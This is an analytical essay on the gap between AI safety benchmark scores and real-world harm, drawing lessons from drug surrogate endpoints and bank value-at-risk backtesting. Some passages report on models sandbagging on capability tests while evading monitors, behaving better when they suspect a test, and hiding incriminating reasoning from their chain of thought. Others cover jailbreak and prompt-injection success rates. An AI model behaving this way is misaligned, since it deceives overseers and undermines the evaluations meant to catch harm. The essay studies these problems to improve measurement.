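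Testing for known risks is sensible, and a fixed list makes models easier to compare. But a failure rate of zero on such a list is no evidence about harms that aren't on it, and only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) explicitly describe their blind spots. The review counts every benchmark once, although developers rely on some far more than others, so the 81% doesn't measure how much of companies' testing covers only known risks.

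Most benchmarks also discard information about severity. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of cases that pass or fail, so a mild insult can count as much as instructions for a weapon. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

A finer scale doesn't solve the problem unless someone has established how it relates to harm. Yu and colleagues give the example of an average toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of a chatbot's replies score 0.45 and the other 5% score 1.0, for an average of 0.48. The developer then trains the chatbot to be more polite. Most replies now score 0.19, but the worst 5% still score 1.0. The average falls to 0.23, but if only the worst replies hurt anyone, the harm has not changed.

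Almost all the benchmarks (94%) come with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, usually just a disclaimer. Designers who try to reduce the uncertainty mostly work on making the judge or the human annotators more reliable. A few report confidence intervals. Distribution shift gets less attention, even though 68% of the benchmarks use isolated single-turn exchanges, unlike many real conversations.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

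Yu and colleagues propose a partial correction for distribution shift: multiply the failure rate for each kind of request by how often users make that request. For example, suppose that one message in 1,000 asks for medical advice that could be dangerous, and one in 100,000 asks about weapons. Two chatbots have the following invented failure rates:

| | Medical requests | Weapons requests | Average of the two rates | Failures per million messages |
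|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 9% | 1% | 5% | 90 |
| Chatbot B | 1% | 9% | 5% | 11 |

The two have the same benchmark score, but A fails about eight times as often in use. In a worked example, Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar scores could differ by an order of magnitude in implied risk. They also used failure rates to estimate an annual liability of around $10,000 for a medium-sized platform, under typical assumptions about severity.

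This weighting corrects only for the mix of topics. Benchmark prompts about weapons may be much harder than those users write, and the correction assumes that the chatbot fails equally often on both. It also doesn't account for severity, and A's mistakes may be less harmful than B's.

Yu and colleagues suggest covering the remaining uncertainty with a safety margin like those engineers use, with the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use. OpenAI's data contradict that assumption, since the rate in the company's self-harm test was about 350 times the rate in ChatGPT traffic. A margin could still be useful for risks the benchmark leaves out, but nobody can treat the measured rate as a lower bound without knowing how the designers chose the prompts.

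Yu and colleagues also examined one benchmark, AIR 2024, in detail. Its designers based their list of risks on 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, which makes it unusually clear whose definition of harm they use. They compared their automated judge with people and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. However, they gave no confidence interval for the 89% refusal rate they reported.

A kappa of 0.86 indicates strong agreement, but it isn't enough to correct a failure rate. Suppose 11% of replies are truly harmful. A judge that misses 22% of them and never flags a harmless reply has a kappa of 0.86. So does a judge that catches every harmful reply and wrongly flags 3.5% of the others. The first would report a failure rate of 8.6% and the second 14%. A reader needs the judge's true and false positive rates to tell whether the published rate is too high or too low.

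### Results before and after safeguards

Developers also have to decide which version of a system to test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organization FAR.AI, 2025) argues that companies should publish results from tests run both before and after they add safeguards. Tests run before show what the model could do for someone who gets past the safeguards by jailbreaking the model, retraining it or stealing its weights. Tests run after show whether the safeguards work, and should include attempts to defeat them.

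With both results, readers can estimate how often attackers would get useful help if the safeguards sometimes fail. Suppose a model gives useful help with 60% of dangerous requests before mitigation and 1% afterwards. If attackers get past the safeguards in 5% of their attempts, they get useful help in 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4% of attempts. Readers need the 60% to calculate the effect of a failed safeguard, and the 1% to know whether the safeguards do anything.

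Bowen and colleagues tried the approach on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions too innocuous to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to build a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
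|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had similar knowledge but very different refusal rates, so readers need both columns to see this important contrast. The experiment is only an illustration, because Bowen and colleagues call their risk thresholds (60% correct and 20% compliance) arbitrary, and a model that complies with a request may still give a wrong answer.

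At the time, OpenAI had published results for o1 from both before and after mitigation. Anthropic had published results from versions of Claude that rarely refuse, and Google had published only results after mitigation. These models are now old, but the distinction still affects how to read a safety report. For example, OpenAI's current tests of how its models respond to harmful requests leave out the system's outer safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous replies, so they measure the effect of safety training but not of the whole product.

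When a model refuses a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, it may be unable to do the task or just unwilling. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. Under this method, a model that completes 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 20 scores 60%. Its actual ability on these tasks lies between 40% and 60%, so the score may overstate it by up to 20 percentage points, provided that the model tries its best whenever it doesn't refuse. That condition may not hold, because Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

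### Safety metrics in three companies' reports

Developers usually release each new model with a system card or model card that describes how they tested it. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of these documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to the safety claim based on it, then to the safeguards, and finally to the risk that remains.

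The table compares similar measures from each company of how safely its models reply to harmful or sensitive requests. It also includes OpenAI's jailbreak test because that result has a confidence interval. The table covers only the text each company uses to introduce or summarize its results. A dash means that this text does not address the point, though the company may still have calculated the figure. The detailed results may contain more, particularly for Anthropic, whose entry comes from a summary.

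| Company and model | Metric | Sample size | Interval | Judge's error against people | Expected shift in use | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Share of difficult prompts with a safe response | — | — | — | Warning, no figure | — |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Share of fixed jailbreak prompts refused | — | 95% | — | Warning, no figure | Sampling error only |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Share of harmful single-turn requests with a harmless response | — | — | — | — | — |
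| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change in an automated safety score | — | — | Automated results only | — | — |

The table describes reporting from earlier in 2026, and all three companies have published new material since. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

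OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the clearest warnings about distribution shift. OpenAI built the difficult prompts around cases its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. It also warns against comparing most scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, judges and datasets change. Half of the prompts in the jailbreak test came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the result a better guide to unfamiliar attacks.

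The confidence interval matters most when a company quotes a result in isolation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval around 91.5% would run from about 87% to 95%, and with 2,000 prompts from about 90% to 93%. Either sample would support the claim of a large improvement, but a company would need the larger one to decide whether the new rate is above 90%.

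Another of OpenAI's tests shows why a report should include the number of attempts. Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads, up from 96.23%. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreak tests over several turns, OpenAI therefore reports the chance that the model withstands every attempt, for different numbers of attempts. This is closer to what a user or regulator wants to know than an average per attempt.

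Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in running a test. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Anthropic's closest equivalent to OpenAI's safe-response rate is the share of harmful single-turn requests that get a harmless response. In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes this rate as high and reports that the model rarely refuses harmless requests, so the high rate does not come from refusing everything.

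Anthropic also publishes a rating, in words, of the risk from misaligned behaviour. It raised this rating from "very low" to "low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that it released in September 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A rating that rises with uncertainty is more informative than one that reflects only the latest test score, but readers can't convert the change into a probability or a number of incidents.

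Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results as differences from an earlier model, such as a +0.10% change for content safety. Readers can't work out the actual score from the difference alone, because it could have moved from 80.0% to 80.1% or from 99.0% to 99.1%. A change this small is also hard to distinguish from chance. If about 1% of replies fail, each model would need to answer its own set of roughly 76,000 prompts before the 95% interval around a change of 0.1 percentage points excluded zero. Fewer would be enough if both models answered the same prompts.

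The Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation method and safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card relies on an earlier card to describe the training data and hardware. Such references avoid repetition but make it harder to tell whether a description still fits the current model.

Google is more explicit about uncertainty when it estimates harm directly. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, written under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind considers how the model might help someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster. It calls its estimates of the resulting harm "highly uncertain" because there is little historical or empirical data. Google uses the estimates to prioritize scenarios, and an estimate can be good enough for that even if it is wrong by a large factor.

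### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. This difference is distribution shift, and adding more test prompts of the same kind does not reduce it.

How large the gap can be depends on how well the model distinguishes tests from real use. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it classifies a conversation as a test, and misbehaves in a share r of all other conversations. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests but also classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it misbehaves in 0.01r of tests and 0.95r of real conversations. The rate in real use is then 95 times the rate in tests, so a rate of 0.1% in tests would mean 9.5% in real use.

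The two recognition rates in this example are close to those Williams and colleagues found for a language model reading transcripts. A model may not recognize tests equally well while taking them, and one that does may not behave differently. For self-harm, OpenAI's rate in use was far below its test rate, the opposite of what this example predicts. Recognizing tests could still have affected the model's behaviour, because difficult test prompts raise the test rate, good behaviour when a model suspects a test lowers it, and the published rates show only the combined result.

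OpenAI looks for this problem in Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model is "metagaming" when it reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI counts a case as "oversight gaming" only if the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that makes the test result less meaningful.

Both measures depend on the model writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A lower rate of written metagaming could therefore mean that the model thinks about tests less often or just writes about them less often. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its account of these limits, noting that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

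Tests that resemble real work should be harder for a model to recognize as tests. To forecast how models will behave after release, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a behaviour was never observed in 54,000 independent tasks, the 3/n rule puts its true rate on tasks of that kind at probably below about 6 per 100,000. This assumes that the monitor catches every case and that the model doesn't behave better because it notices the simulation.

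### What the rules require

As of December 2026, the main rules for developers of the most capable models differ in what companies must disclose and who receives it.

| Rule | What companies report | Who receives it | Must uncertainty appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Technical documentation; for companies that sign the code, a safety report on each of their most capable models | AI Office | Yes, in a form that the company largely chooses |
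| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and serious incidents | The public; incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar disclosures, with incident reports due within 72 hours | The public; incidents go to the state | No |
| White House accord (voluntary) | A roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The public | No |

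The EU comes closest to asking developers to report part of the gap. The code's chapter on safety and security applies to models that could pose large-scale risks. Companies that sign it commit to evaluations with internal validity, meaning the result is correct for the test setting, and external validity, meaning the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Internal validity corresponds roughly to sampling and judge error, and external validity to distribution shift. Signatories also commit to a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in their assessments, similar to what Yu and colleagues recommend.

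However, a company can meet these commitments without publishing an interval or a judge's error rates. Martino Lena criticizes the code for letting companies decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Even where companies must justify their criteria for acceptable risk, they can decide what counts as an adequate justification. Two companies could therefore both comply but send the AI Office reports that it cannot compare.

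Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act. It could, for example, ask for the human labels behind a company's automated judge and calculate the judge's error rates. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

Otherwise, outside testing before release depends largely on companies' decisions. Martino Lena gives the example of Anthropic, which did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

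California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prescribe how to measure a risk or express uncertainty.

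The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms that ordinary safety tests measure. It covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that worsens many users' eating disorders one at a time would not count. For the disasters the definition does cover, incident reports provide evidence about actual harm, not just a surrogate for it. But a year without a report is weak evidence about an event that might happen once in several decades.

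*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. California still has to settle important points, such as how much detail companies must include in their safety frameworks. If the state asks for more, companies may have to describe the uncertainty in their results, which the statute does not mention.

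New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and a newer Illinois law both follow California's approach. The Illinois law also requires annual audits by independent third parties and sets rules for publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. California has passed two more laws on auditing. One directs a state agency to convene groups to develop standards for auditors, and the other creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

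The scope of these audits will determine what they reveal about the gap. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on the bills, compares them to financial audits and says they are meant to verify that companies follow the law and their own safety protocols. An auditor could confirm that a company ran its judge on 10,000 replies as its protocol required, even if no one had compared the judge's labels with people's. To find measurement error, the auditor would have to relabel some of the replies, or the protocol would have to require relabeling.

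Auditing is also the main commitment with a date in the White House accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by then.

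The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the commitments covers how companies measure harm or report uncertainty. The companies write the January standards themselves, so any company could require itself to check its judges against human labels or to compare test results with behaviour after release.

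## Case histories: surrogate endpoints in medicine and risk models in banking

The rules for AI developers mostly let companies decide how to describe the uncertainty in their safety results. Since the 1990s, drug regulators and bank supervisors have had stricter rules, which let companies rely on a surrogate measure but often require them to check it later against actual outcomes.

### Surrogate endpoints

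In medicine, a clinical endpoint measures how a patient feels or functions, or whether the patient survives. These outcomes can take years to appear, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as cholesterol levels rather than heart attacks. Under US law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant ordinary approval based on a surrogate that reliably predicts clinical benefit. If the surrogate is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, the FDA can grant accelerated approval, which obliges the company to run further trials. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists both kinds.

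### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed a sensible way to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea on heart attack survivors who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first tried a drug on each patient. Only those whose extra beats it suppressed entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. By the surrogate measure, the treatment had therefore already worked for everyone in the main trial.

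NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

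The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, but there was about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, so success on the surrogate did not mean less harm.

Fainting, new heart attacks and other nonlethal complications were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the extra deaths. Doctors treating patients outside a trial would also have struggled to notice these deaths, because some heart attack survivors die anyway and the doctors would have had no placebo group for comparison.

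*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026), a review, accepts the finding for heart attack survivors but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to patients with other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence. Like a surrogate, an estimate of the gap between surrogate and actual harm can become unreliable under distribution shift.

### Validating a surrogate across trials

Statisticians distinguish two ways a surrogate can track survival. Patient-level surrogacy means that patients with better surrogate results tend to live longer. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival. A company that wants to use the surrogate in place of survival needs evidence of trial-level surrogacy, which takes several randomized trials that measured both the surrogate and survival.

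*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) shows that a surrogate in breast cancer can predict how individual patients will fare but not how well a treatment will work. Doctors sometimes give drugs before surgery and then check whether any cancer remains in the tissue they remove. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But across trials, a treatment's effect on remaining cancer explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death (trial-level R² = 0.03). Another surrogate, the time a patient lives without a recurrence after surgery, had a trial-level R² of 0.85 for overall survival. Using it roughly halves the time needed to get an answer, from about 13 years to 6 in one group of patients.

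Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a good patient-level surrogate can fail. A drug may have side effects that shorten life without affecting the surrogate. Some tumours may be easier to treat, so they disappear before surgery and return less often whichever drug the patient receives. Doctors may also react to the surrogate by treating patients with remaining cancer more aggressively after surgery, which evens out survival.

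The correlation r in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem corresponds to a patient-level correlation in medicine, because it compares cases under a single base policy. It doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the policy. The theorem accounts for such changes with the χ² penalty, which has to cover the worst case. Data on past policy changes with known effects on both the safety score and the harm would replace that worst-case assumption.

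*Surrogate threshold effect* (Burzykowski and Buyse, 2006) proposed a measure of the same name, which a company could also calculate from trial-level data and publish. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a nonzero effect on the real outcome, such as survival. Researchers plot the treatment's effect on survival against its effect on the surrogate, with one point for each past trial. They then fit a line and draw 95% prediction limits around it. The threshold is the effect on the surrogate at which the limit closer to "no effect on survival" reaches that value.

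*Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) puts this threshold at a hazard ratio of 0.93, based on 10 trials in early colorectal cancer. A hazard ratio of 0.93 means that the rate of recurrence or death is 7% lower with the new treatment. Suppose a new trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.90 with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.96. The treatment clearly delays recurrence, but the interval extends above 0.93, so the trial doesn't support a prediction that patients will live longer. An interval from 0.80 to 0.90 would support that prediction because all of it is below 0.93.

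These thresholds can be fragile. In advanced colorectal cancer, the same analysis gave a threshold of 0.86. Leaving out one trial of 150 patients moved it to 0.77, so a treatment would need to cut the rate of progression or death by 23% instead of 14%. The relationship between surrogate and outcome can also weaken over time. For the same cancer, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports a trial-level R² of 0.98 from 10 early trials and 0.46 from 22 later ones. One likely reason is that more effective second treatments had become available to patients whose cancer progressed. A developer that validated a safety score against harm would have to repeat the validation as models and users changed.

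### The FDA's public table

The 21st Century Cures Act required the FDA to publish its list of surrogate endpoints. The first version appeared in 2018, and the agency updates it every six months. Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak (2022), in *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints*, describe how they and other FDA staff built the list. They hoped to correct the belief that the agency accepted only a few surrogates. The list covers more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group.

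For each surrogate endpoint, the FDA's table gives the disease, the patients, the type of approval and how the drug works, but it has no column for the strength of the evidence. Joshua Wallach told MDedge, a medical news site, that the table was a great first step but lacked this "key column". He and his colleagues took 37 of the listed surrogates, for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer, and searched for published meta-analyses of trials that linked them to any clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the surrogates (59%), according to Emory University. The FDA may hold unpublished evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

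The FDA's table of surrogate endpoints lists dystrophin, a muscle protein, as a surrogate for accelerated approval in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, but gives no minimum level. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) recount in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that key FDA staff thought a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of normal. In 2016 the agency approved a drug that raised it to less than 1%. In November 2025 that drug's maker published trial results for two similar drugs, and neither made a statistically significant difference to patients' ability to climb stairs.

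Publishing the FDA's list of surrogate endpoints without the supporting evidence may have encouraged drug developers to use weak ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* argues that developers treat every listed surrogate as accepted, whatever the evidence for it. The FDA warns that it decides case by case and that a surrogate suitable for one drug may not suit another. The list also leaves out surrogates that failed in later trials, which protects companies from repeating a mistake but hides how often surrogates fail.

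### Late and negative confirmatory trials

Companies have often been late with the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 of these trials for approvals from 2012 to mid-2021 and found that 54% missed their due date, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Congress tightened the rules in 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way at the time of approval and can withdraw a drug faster, and companies must report progress every 180 days. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawals of cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six from 1999 to 2021. They also cite an analysis in which the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. If those periods refer to the year of approval, part of the fall is an artifact, because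 a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have been withdrawn after nine years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports an average of 5.0 years for 23 US withdrawals of drugs approved on the basis of trials without a control group.

Delays are less common than they were, but they still occur. Dardouri and DiStefano, in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 confirmatory requirements overdue as of January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, and seven were more than a year late. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 cancer approvals, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, and it advises patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning.

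The completed trials have given mixed results. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 accelerated approvals for cancer from 2012 to 2020. Trials had shown longer survival for 27 of them and had failed to show it for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. Sixteen of the 90 had been withdrawn. Naci and colleagues also estimate that early access added about 76,000 years of life for patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people. Three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain.

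A confirmatory trial doesn't always measure the outcome that matters. Naci and colleagues cite earlier research finding that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on a surrogate again to confirm the benefit. This resembles an AI developer using the same judge to train a model and to check it. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were ordinary approvals based on surrogates, so the special duty to confirm the benefit did not apply to them.

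The FDA can also order safety studies outside this pathway, and these have similar problems. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that the manufacturer run a long safety study. By late 2025 the company had enrolled 21 of the planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

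### What medicine has that AI developers lack

Medical researchers can measure the gap between a surrogate endpoint and actual harm because they randomly assign treatment and record whether each patient in a trial died. They can also pool trials, since different companies use the same surrogate for the same disease.

AI developers have some of what a trial like CAST requires. They can assign users to different versions of a model at random, and many already do so to compare features. They also have enough users to detect even rare harms. If a new version doubled the rate of serious injury from 1 to 2 per 100,000 people, a trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the 1,498 patients in CAST but feasible for a popular chatbot.

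AI developers seldom know whether a user was injured. Without outcome data from linked health records or a follow-up survey, a trial of any size would only compare one set of a judge's labels with another. Developers also lack stable surrogate measures to pool, because companies use different tests and revise them between releases.

### Value at risk and the Basel backtest

Banks have fewer problems with missing outcomes. A trading bank uses a risk model to calculate its value at risk (VaR), a loss it should rarely exceed. For example, a bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100.

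The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body whose standards national regulators turn into law, decided in 1996 to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. This gave banks a reason to underestimate their risk, since a lower estimate let them hold less capital. The committee therefore added a backtest, in which a bank counts the exceptions over about 250 trading days, or one year. An exception is a day when the bank's loss was larger than its value at risk (VaR) for that day.

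The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* contains the current version of the test. The number of exceptions determines a zone and a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement. The last three columns of the table show how often a bank would fall in each zone if its true daily chance of an exception were 1%, 2% or 4%, assuming that exceptions occur independently.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | True chance 1% | True chance 2% | True chance 4% |
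|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 3% |
| 5–9 | Yellow (now "amber") | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% | 43% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 54% |

A bank in the red zone must hold a third more capital than one in the green zone with the same measured risk. The original rules, with multipliers from 3 to 4, imposed the same proportional penalty. The yellow zone exists because five to nine exceptions (days when losses exceed VaR) could result from either bad luck with a sound model or a poor model. Even with a year of daily data, a bank whose losses exceed its VaR twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of being placed in the green zone.

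The backtest counts exceptions regardless of size, so when the VaR is $10 million, a loss of $11 million counts the same as a loss of $1 billion. Since the latest reform, the capital requirement depends on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, which does take size into account. The backtest still uses VaR as a surrogate because expected shortfall is harder to check against a short record.

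### Profit-and-loss attribution

A bank can pass a backtest with a poor model if markets are calm. The newer profit-and-loss attribution test checks whether the risk model values the bank's positions the same way as its traders' pricing models. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, each trading desk must pass both this test and its own backtest to use internal models, with new results every quarter.

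A bank's risk model often differs from its pricing model because the risk model has to run quickly across the whole bank. It may use a few interest rates where the pricing model uses dozens, or leave out some features of a complex contract. For each of the last 250 days, the bank uses each model to calculate how much the positions held at the end of the previous day changed in value. The bank holds these positions fixed because, as the BIS's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains, risk models generally assume a static portfolio, while traders buy and sell all day.

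The bank then calculates the Spearman correlation to check whether the two models rank the days in the same order from worst to best. It also calculates the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to check whether the models produce the same distribution of gains and losses. This distance also puts an upper bound on the loss of coverage in conformal prediction.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Consequence for the desk |
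|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | below 0.09 | May use its internal model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | May use it, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70 | above 0.12 | Must use the standard formula |

A desk gets a green result only if both statistics are in the green range, and a red result if either is in the red range. Suppose a risk model always shows half of the true gain or loss. The ranking is perfect, so the correlation is 1. But if daily results follow a bell curve, the distance is about 0.16, and the desk fails. A bank that published only the correlation would hide this error. Similarly, a judge's severity ratings could correlate highly with human ratings and still all be lower than them.

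Markets Media, a trade publication, reported an early dispute over the definition because two parts of the rules described the comparison differently. Under one reading, banks would have used traders' pricing models on both sides, and the test would mainly have shown whether the risk model left out any market factors. Under the other, the test would also have checked the risk model's accuracy and been harder to pass.

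The attribution test comes close to a published measure of mismatch that carries consequences. It compares a simpler model with a better one on the same cases, and a bank loses a privilege if the difference exceeds limits set in advance. The test's weakness is that the better model, which is used for pricing, can also be wrong. For assets that rarely trade, the "true" value is itself an estimate.

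### What banks publish and how they responded

Basel's disclosure rules require banks with approved internal models to publish their VaR and compare it with their actual gains and losses. Some banks chart both for every trading day in their annual reports. Supervisors also see material that banks mostly keep confidential, including results for individual desks, the daily data behind the tests and model documentation.

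The public charts allowed outsiders to check the models. In 2008, Christophe Pérignon, Zi Yin Deng and Zhi Jun Wang extracted the daily figures for Canada's six largest banks from their annual reports. With accurate 99% VaRs, they would have expected 74 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, but they found two. The banks were overstating their risk, even though this raised their capital requirements. The researchers attributed the overstatement partly to extreme caution and partly to models that underestimated the benefits of diversification.

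Confidential data from US banks show a similar pattern. James O'Brien and Paweł Szerszeń of the Federal Reserve reported in 2014 that large banks' VaRs were very conservative before the financial crisis. The more serious fault appeared during the crisis, when losses exceeded VaR too often and in clusters. A simple statistical model based on each bank's own trading results was more accurate in both periods. After a decade of backtesting, the penalty had evidently not led these banks to use the most accurate model available.

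There is also evidence that banks gamed VaR. Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found in 2017 that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the following quarter. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress. This pattern suggests that banks understated their risk when capital was most valuable to them, although it can't establish intent.

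In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office was exceeding its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. It switched to a new model that cut its reported VaR by about half, which ended the breach without reducing its positions. Those positions went on to lose more than $6 billion. The bank's investigation later found spreadsheet errors in the new model, including one that understated volatility. A backtest, which looks back over a year, would have been slow to catch this change, but comparing the old and new models on the same positions would have shown the difference immediately.

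Evidence on the attribution test itself is thin, partly because the EU and the UK have repeatedly postponed the reforms that contain it.

### Daily results and AI logs

Backtesting works because trading produces a profit or loss every day, in the same unit as the forecast, and a bank's accountants record it whatever the risk model predicted. But a bank learns little from a year of ordinary days about the rare losses that can destroy it.

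AI developers have plenty of data that arrives frequently. Williams and colleagues' comparison of forecast and actual failure rates in ChatGPT was in effect a backtest. A company could publish such forecasts at every release, along with the number that missed by more than a stated factor. Forecasting 20 kinds of behaviour at each of five releases a year would give it 100 comparisons annually, though they would not be independent. It could also run a version of the attribution test by having people relabel a fixed sample of replies whenever it changes its judge.

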